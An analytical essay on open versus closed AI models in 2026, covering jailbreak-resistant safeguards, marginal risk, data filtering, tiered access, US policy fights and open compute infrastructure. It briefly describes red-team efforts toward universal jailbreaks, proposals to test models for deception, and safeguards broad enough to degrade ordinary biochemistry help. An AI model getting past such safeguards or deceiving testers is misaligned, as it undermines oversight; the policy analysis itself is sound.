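These defences are imperfect. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past its safeguards on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

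### What restriction costs

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that secrecy excludes people who would find mistakes. He writes that "safety is error correction" and that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. The universities behind many of AI's founding discoveries now have almost no access to the most advanced systems. He proposes a research commons. Public and philanthropic money would give researchers from many institutions the compute and models to work at the frontier. He says he does not support openness at all costs. Such a commons could let independent researchers study a dangerous model while its weights stay unpublished.

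Defenders also need access to the most capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, which brought the total to roughly 200. The same post estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Anthropic had admitted about one in a thousand.

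That comparison makes the restriction look worse than it was, because a partner that fixes widely used software protects everyone who installs the fix. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first 50 or so partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Giving more people a tool for finding flaws would not by itself speed up that work, although Mythos Preview can also write fixes.

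Organisations outside the programme still depended on others to protect them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. Many organisations take weeks to install a security update, and attackers can use the announcement of a fix to find the flaw. A small hospital could therefore be at risk from a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

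The other cost is that a company gains public power without public accountability. Stanger accepts that holding back Mythos Preview may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm decided this without public deliberation or any means of holding it to account. Outsiders also had little basis for judging when the restriction should end. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and admitted that Fable 5's were too broad. But customers and rivals had to take Anthropic's word that its safeguards had become adequate within a week.

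### How much danger does publication add?

Marginal risk is the extra danger that publishing a model creates, compared with what people can already do using closed models, older open models and ordinary tools. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 organisations a year with existing tools. A powerful closed model with imperfect safeguards raises that to 1,100, and publishing an equally capable model would raise it to 1,300. The marginal risk of publication is 200 break-ins a year, because the closed model already adds the other 100. If another developer were going to publish an equally capable model six months later, the first release would cause only about 100 additional break-ins in total.

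Smith and colleagues recommend this comparison and cite research suggesting that many harms depend more on how capable and widely available a model is than on whether its weights are public. If any paying customer can get a closed model to plan an attack, publishing the weights of a similar model adds little risk.

An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that an open model can become relatively more dangerous without changing, because closed models have become safer. If the closed model's safeguards improved until it caused only 10 extra break-ins instead of 100, the marginal risk of publishing an equally capable model would rise from 200 to 290.

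Comparing each release only with the one before also hides gradual increases in risk. If ten successive releases each increase the number of break-ins by 5%, none looks alarming, but together they increase it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer that uses marginal risk to justify a release should therefore also report the total risk and say whether the baseline includes its own earlier models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds both benefits and risks in open-weight models. These models help researchers and people with fewer resources, but their developers can't recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to trace. The experts left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Mythos Preview made that question more urgent after the report came out in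 February 2026, but the thousands of flaws the model found don't answer it, because attackers and defenders could both use them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data, could make a model safer to publish because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than just train it to stop refusing.

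Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points), and the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

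One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning. A developer can filter instructions for attacks out of the training data, but a model that understands code well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders who want to test their own systems.

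Filtering training data may work better in biology, where an attacker needs more specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text did not restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering gives less protection against someone who already has the right scientific papers. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter had removed.

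### Giving different people different access

Tiered access lets a provider offer most of a model's abilities to everyone and the dangerous ones only to people it has checked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together, share the same underlying model. The public gets Fable with all its safeguards, while vetted security teams get Mythos with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three tiers, and it runs a separate programme for life scientists.

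Most users lose little to the safeguards. In June, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. The gap reflects tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The safeguards mainly hinder people in particular professions. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so a student of ordinary biochemistry got worse help than a law student.

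Stanger also favours tiers, but wants access to the most dangerous capabilities to work like a driving licence. Users would prove who and where they are, without needing approval from a company that might dislike their research or see them as competitors. Anthropic's version leaves more to the provider's discretion. A public rule with a right of appeal would reduce that discretion, though identity checks alone wouldn't stop a criminal who has a clean record or uses a stolen account.

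Tiered access can't work for a model whose weights are public, because everyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities. An open developer can restrict abilities only by publishing a less capable or filtered model and withholding the full one.

A developer of open models could also delay publishing a model until maintainers had fixed the flaws it found. Anthropic waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. The delay helps only if maintainers use the time to fix flaws. If they have 10,000 to fix and manage 1,000 a month, a three-month wait leaves 7,000 for attackers to find.

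One company can give defenders some months by holding back a model, but that delay also ends when somebody else publishes an equally good one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored the original Fable 5 on Raschka's general index, although open models tend to lag further behind in cybersecurity.

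### The 2026 dispute in Washington

The US government first sought early access to the most capable models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

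The government soon had more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. By mid-July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). It could do this only because those models were closed.

Open models were harder to control, and many of the best were Chinese. US officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

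The signatories acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can be stolen and outsiders can't see when they fail. They asked policymakers to fund compute and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

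Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list. Two days before the letter, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, said that scrutiny of such models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI said it supported openness within a "national framework" but did not explain how that would work.

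Google and OpenAI signed within days. That left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The list of signatories eventually grew to more than 250 names. It includes eight of the 11 launch partners that received Mythos Preview in April, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. An organisation can support open weights in general and still accept restricted access to a particular model, especially if it has access itself.

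Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using them. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

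This position is more moderate than Anthropic's critics suggested, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because limits on chips and distillation would also slow its Chinese competitors. The letter's signatories have interests too, since many sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when models are cheap. These interests justify checking both sides' arguments but don't justify dismissing them.

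In early August, the White House left open models out of its framework for implementing the June order. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework would stay unpublished, covered voluntary reviews of closed models, and stated that it did not restrict open models after release. Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models later, according to The Daily Signal (2026). They left Chinese models for separate negotiations.

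The exemption spares open developers a process that they might find slow and costly, but it exempts the models for which safety testing before release matters most. If testers discover a danger after release, a provider can repair or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that others have downloaded. The secrecy also prevents developers and the public from checking whether the government applies its rules fairly.

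### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement on 14 July. He wants a watchdog based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and that polices them under government supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first voluntarily share their models with the watchdog up to 30 days before release. It would test the models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Eventually, models would have to pass before they could be offered in the United States. If the watchdog found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

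Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Three days after Hassabis published the idea, news emerged that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom formerly advised US government agencies on AI.

Stanger considers the plan much better than case-by-case intervention but expects it to fail for two reasons. First, a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Facebook committed over $200 million to an Oversight Board for content decisions, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Second, even if a model passed every test, its users could still be unable to switch providers, check what their provider is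 running or influence its rules.

The comparison with Facebook is only partly fair. Brokers can't dissolve FINRA when they object to its decisions, because the law requires most of them to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Hassabis's proposed body could be similarly independent if Congress gave it a legal basis and its funders did not choose its testers. Stanger's second point is correct, but it is an argument for additional rules on portability and disclosure, since a body that tests for biological weapons doesn't also have to solve customer lock-in.

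The effect on open models would depend largely on where the threshold is set. A test that a large company can easily afford could stop a university from publishing a model at all. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. He also notes that testing would have to be global to be effective, since a developer could otherwise publish weights abroad, where anyone could download them.

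### Which mistake is worse?

Publishing a dangerous model is irreversible, while withholding a safe one looks easier to correct, because the developer can publish it later. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, so if the caution was a mistake, it did little harm.

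Centralisation gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts, because the few companies with the best models gain customers, money and influence over the rules that decide who may compete with them. If AI research speeds up, exclusive access could help a small group seize power. The harm from withholding a model is also less visible than the harm from releasing it. People can identify the victims of an attack, but not the researcher who would have found a flaw or the company that never started. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to restrict models too much, although competition for customers also gives developers a reason to release them too soon.

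Testing models before release can reduce both the number of dangerous models published and the number of safe ones withheld. Suppose two of every 100 models are dangerous. Publishing all 100 would release two dangerous models, and withholding all 100 would keep back 98 safe ones. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would let through 0.2 dangerous models on average and hold back about ten safe ones. Real tests may be much less accurate, especially in biology, where nobody can responsibly build a weapon to find out whether a model's instructions work.

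The right amount of caution also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. In cybersecurity, a few months' delay lets maintainers fix many flaws, after which wider access becomes safer. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A few months' delay would help little there, so a model with that ability should stay restricted much longer. A developer who wants to publish its weights should first show that the ability is gone.

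## Can the infrastructure beneath the models be opened?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people still need machines to run it. Kimi K3 fills the memory of 18 H100 chips. If each chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, running one copy costs about $33,000 a month (18 × 2.50 × 730), whether it answers ten questions a day or ten thousand. A hosting company can spread that cost over thousands of customers, but a clinic with 20 doctors can't. Training a successor costs far more. People who can download a model may therefore still depend on a few companies to run and replace it.

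People can reduce this dependence in five main ways: by running smaller models on their own hardware, using public supercomputers, pooling machines over the internet, making it easier to change providers, or putting AI systems under the control of local communities.

### Running models at home

The free program llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023, runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. To write each token, a computer has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually limits how fast it can write. The program can store each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. A model with 7 billion parameters then takes up 3.5 gigabytes, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can write at most about 28 tokens a second. With a model ten times larger, it would manage about three. Stanger reports that Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a chip for personal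 computers that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which is still only about 4% of Kimi K3's size.

Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied 7,681 code changes that llama.cpp accepted over three years. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes at first but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team did more. Hugging Face gained the most influence. Many people look for models on its site, and its staff wrote the tool that converts those models into llama.cpp's format and the feature that loads them straight from the site. In February 2026 the company hired Gerganov and his core team.

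Chip makers influence which hardware works well. By 2026, Nvidia was making about half of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, which is meant to work with any company's graphics chips. One change added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have. Open-model developers did only 6.7% of the work to make models run in llama.cpp.

These counts measure work on the code, so they measure power over users only indirectly. A feature for Nvidia's chips, for example, doesn't make other chips slower. The licence of llama.cpp also remains permissive, so anyone could copy the code and carry on without Hugging Face. But they would have to replace the company's paid maintainers, keep the 104 families of models the program already supports working, and add new ones as they arrive. Hugging Face can influence which models people find and how easily they run, but it can't switch off a copy on somebody's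 laptop, so it has much less power than a closed provider.

Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for this maintenance. They also want developers who publish large models to supply tested code for at least one system other than Nvidia's. This would move the work to the people who benefit from a model's release, but the threshold for a "large" model would have to be high enough not to discourage small laboratories from publishing.

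### Public supercomputers and public models

EuroHPC, a joint programme of the European Union and participating countries, runs supercomputers and a network of "AI Factories" that offer researchers and start-ups computing time and technical help. Hundreds of projects share JUPITER, its machine at Jülich in Germany. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 2% of the computing capacity Anthropic alone had in late 2025.

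The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024, with computing time from public agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier warning from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society that such a resource would depend on the companies it was supposed to counterbalance.

Some public institutions also build models. The larger version of Apertus, Switzerland's national model, has 70 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM, a European research project, has trained a model with 9 billion parameters and worked on one with 32 billion, using public supercomputers in several countries.

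In a larger project, the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn in June 2026 to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how hard it is to train a trillion-parameter model on JUPITER, a machine built for general science. A graphics chip on JUPITER exchanges data with its own processor 36 times as fast as with chips in other parts of the machine. At first, each chip processed only 90 tokens a second, but software changes raised that to about 1,300. At that speed, a group of 384 chips would need about 14 months to process 18 trillion tokens, down from more than 16 years. The consortium has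 contributed some of its changes to free software that other public projects can use.

葉 (2026) reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* ("Europe's independent AI project EUROPA challenges US and Chinese tech giants") that the EUROPA consortium expects to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says Europe has the technical resources but needs more investment, and that European companies still have to be persuaded to use European systems.

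Public ownership of the machines also leaves Europe dependent on Nvidia's chips, and start-ups may get used to relying on the company. The research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich says in *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* that it is expanding its services through Nvidia's start-up programme.

### A research commons

The Marin project, which began at Stanford University and now belongs mainly to the non-profit Open Athena, resembles the research commons that Konwinski proposes. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, publishing its code, data recipe and measurements during the work. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team also published a prediction of the model's score, based on runs 300 times smaller. Outsiders can therefore check whether the method worked.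 Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December.

Marin is tiny by commercial standards. Its full-time staff grew from one to ten in a year, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. The model trains on 11 racks of Nvidia chips, according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) ("A 535B model 'live-streams' three months of training"). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* prices such a rack at about $3 million, so 11 would cost about $33 million. The four biggest spenders, at $700 billion a year, spend that much in about 25 minutes.

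Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing time through their foundation. Earlier Marin models used chips that Google provided free. The project depends on donors to train another large model, though they can't take back what it has already published.

Konwinski accepts that a commons can't match private budgets and hopes scarcity will lead researchers to ideas that richer laboratories overlook. Marin's team found a training recipe that was 3.6 times as fast in practice as its own previous one. This shows that a small team can make large gains, but not that richer laboratories had overlooked the ideas behind them.

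### Training over the internet

Thousands of people could also pool their machines to train a model together. The main obstacle is communication. When many chips train one model, each works on different text, and they regularly have to combine what they have learned into one set of changes to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, as an example. At 32 bits per parameter, exchanging one full set of changes over a typical home connection of 60 megabits a second would take

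$$\frac{2\times 671\times 10^{9}\times 32}{60\times 10^{6}}\approx 720{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last roughly 5,000 years.

Participants can avoid most of this by training separately for longer between exchanges and sending only the most important changes, in fewer bits. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

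The team called the training run the largest of its kind. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. At least 70 participants contributed, but the organisers expected each to have eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few individuals can afford.

Ordinary computers can help train a model if each holds only a section of it. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters this way. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and the run continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training was 63% as efficient as in a data centre.

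The table compares the number of operations used to train each of these models with 10²⁶, the rough figure given earlier for training a capable model. Every total except Marin's is estimated at six operations per parameter per training token.

| Model | Source of the machines | Training operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora's 8.6B model | 330 contributed machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.03% |
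| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
| Marin 535B | Huang Foundation's gift | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models overall. Compute for internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and for frontier runs fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate it would take at least five years to close (4⁵ ≈ 1,000), and Epoch AI doubts it will close this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have trained one model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. Microsoft's Atlanta data centre could train around 70 in the same time, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20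 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

Open participation still needs gatekeepers. Covenant's validator scores each participant's work and selects at most 20 contributions per round. Agora's "Authorizer" admits machines and assigns them to parts of the model. Both help keep out saboteurs, but whoever controls the rules could also exclude legitimate participants.

Agora's design also conflicts with the purpose of publishing weights. No participant holds the whole model, so contributors can share in any income from it. Avraham and colleagues see this as a way to pay for open participation, but it also means that a contributor who leaves over a dispute has no complete copy to take.

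Spreading machines over many sites doesn't necessarily spread ownership either. Epoch AI calculates that one company could train a model across 23 sites, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, for less than 1% more in construction costs. But training across many owners' machines would make it harder to enforce safety rules that rely on monitoring a few large data centres.

### Moving between providers

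People who can't run a large model themselves still benefit if they can easily leave the company that runs it for them. Stanger wants users to be able to take their accumulated context to another provider, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers.

Some of the necessary standards and rules exist. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and its rivals adopted, lets a company connect its database or calendar to different models in the same way. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching. A user's history is harder to move than a phone number, because a phone number works the same on every network, while a new assistant may interpret the history differently.

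Such rules cost far less than building data centres. In the earlier example, a company that paid $10,000 a month for a model faced $60,000 in switching costs, so its provider could overcharge it by almost 25% over two years. If common formats cut the switching cost to $12,000, the provider could overcharge it by only 5%. Gahntz recommends interoperability and lower cloud switching costs because they would help in most of his four market scenarios.

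Portability may also help the largest providers, since it lets a small company's customers leave as easily as a large one's. Whoever controls the common format can favour features that their own products already have. A complete, portable record of someone's conversations would be valuable to a thief. And if customers have no alternative provider, portability can't create one.

### Libraries that run their own AI

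Stanger proposes a federation in which public libraries and other local institutions run AI systems for their communities. The proposal builds on an idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They use the term Kami, after the local spirits of Japanese folklore, for a small AI system that serves one community.

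A county historical society might have a Kami that answers questions about the deeds, newspapers and oral histories in its collection. It would cite the box and folder behind each answer, and if a resident noticed a misdated photograph, her correction would go into the archive. The Kami would run within a fixed limit on compute and shut down after three years unless the society's board renewed it. Local AI is most useful in cases like this, where the community knows things that outsiders don't.

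Stanger estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. She estimates that a full national system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. That is $10 billion to $15 billion a year, at most about 2% of what the industry now spends on infrastructure annually. She shares how she derived these figures only on request. Most of the founding institutions would probably have to adapt somebody else's open model, since $10 million is far too little to train a frontier model and run it for three years.

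Stanger points to Taiwan as proof that the approach works. In 2024 the government recruited 447 citizens by lottery to discuss deepfake investment scams online. Support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points as they weighed the trade-offs, while nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government used some of their conclusions in a law. This is good evidence that ordinary people can help write rules for technology, but the participants weren't running an AI system. A trial in a few dozen libraries would be a better test of Stanger's proposal.

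A library board could also abuse local control by leaving out records that embarrass powerful families, or by stopping its Kami from discussing certain subjects. Residents could at least complain at a board meeting or use a neighbouring county's system. But if every library adapted the same open model, they might all inherit its mistakes.

### Can half a remedy do harm?

Lovén argues that adopting only some of these remedies can be worse than adopting none, because powerful organisations will exploit whatever is missing. Auditing open-weight models still depends on whoever owns the chips if compute isn't public. If compute is public but the models are closed, the body that allocates access becomes the new gatekeeper. Lovén would tie the remedies together, for example by requiring public computing centres to provide open-weight models.

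The essay offers no data or formal model to support its claim that a partial remedy can be worse than none, and the auditing example doesn't establish it. Publishing weights lets more people examine a model. Renting 18 H100s for a week at $2.50 an hour each costs about $7,600, which many universities can afford. Retraining the model to see how particular data affected it would cost far more, so some audits would still be too expensive. Open weights alone could still do harm indirectly if politicians treated them as a reason not to fund public compute.

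Europe has provided public compute both with and without a firm expectation that the resulting models would be open. In the earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, start-ups trained models on public supercomputers and then had to either release the models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A winner could therefore use public machines and keep its model private. Lovén warns about this gap, but it doesn't mean Europe would have been better off without the competition.

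The competition that EUROPA won comes closer to Lovén's solution, because the European Commission expects it to produce open models. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would fit in the memory of four H100s, so many universities could run and examine it. Gahntz also favours attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

Someone still has to choose which projects get public compute. The EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in advance that it would fund only one project. Each such project would use 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity, so 40 would fill its machines and leave nothing for other science. Lovén accepts that public compute moves the power to choose from investors to the people who write the allocation rules. Those people can publish their criteria and hear appeals, which investors have little reason to do. They could also divide the computing time among several teams,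 which would produce more varied but probably less capable models. Because the award lasts only a year, someone will have to decide again who trains EUROPA's successor.

### What happened to the open internet

Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent for open AI infrastructure. Vint Cerf helped develop the protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Telecoms and computing companies had good reasons to prefer closed systems, but new businesses could start online without their permission.

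Large platforms grew on the open protocols anyway. Anyone can run an email server, but most people use one of a few big services, partly because they filter spam well. Small servers struggle to get their messages past those filters. Social networks became powerful through records of who knows whom, and the web's protocols provided no way to move those records between services. Konwinski lists cloud computing as a benefit of an open internet, but three companies now have 61% of that market.

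The internet's open protocols did more to keep it open to competition than to keep it decentralised. Google could overtake older search engines without anyone's permission, and people who own their domain name can change email providers without changing their email address. Open standards for AI could protect competition in a similar way.

They would do less to help newcomers run a competitive service. In the 1990s, a student could host a website on a spare computer, whereas a large AI model needs a room full of expensive chips. Lovén calls models non-rival in use, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. That is true of weights, which people can copy freely, but a chip that is busy with one job can't do another.

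Openness can also leave a community paying to supply data for other people's products. Stanger cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation showing that AI companies' crawlers used 50% more of its bandwidth while human visits to Wikipedia fell. A local archive that published everything could face the same costs. It might do better to follow the Māori broadcaster's example and keep control of its recordings while letting people use the model it trains on them.
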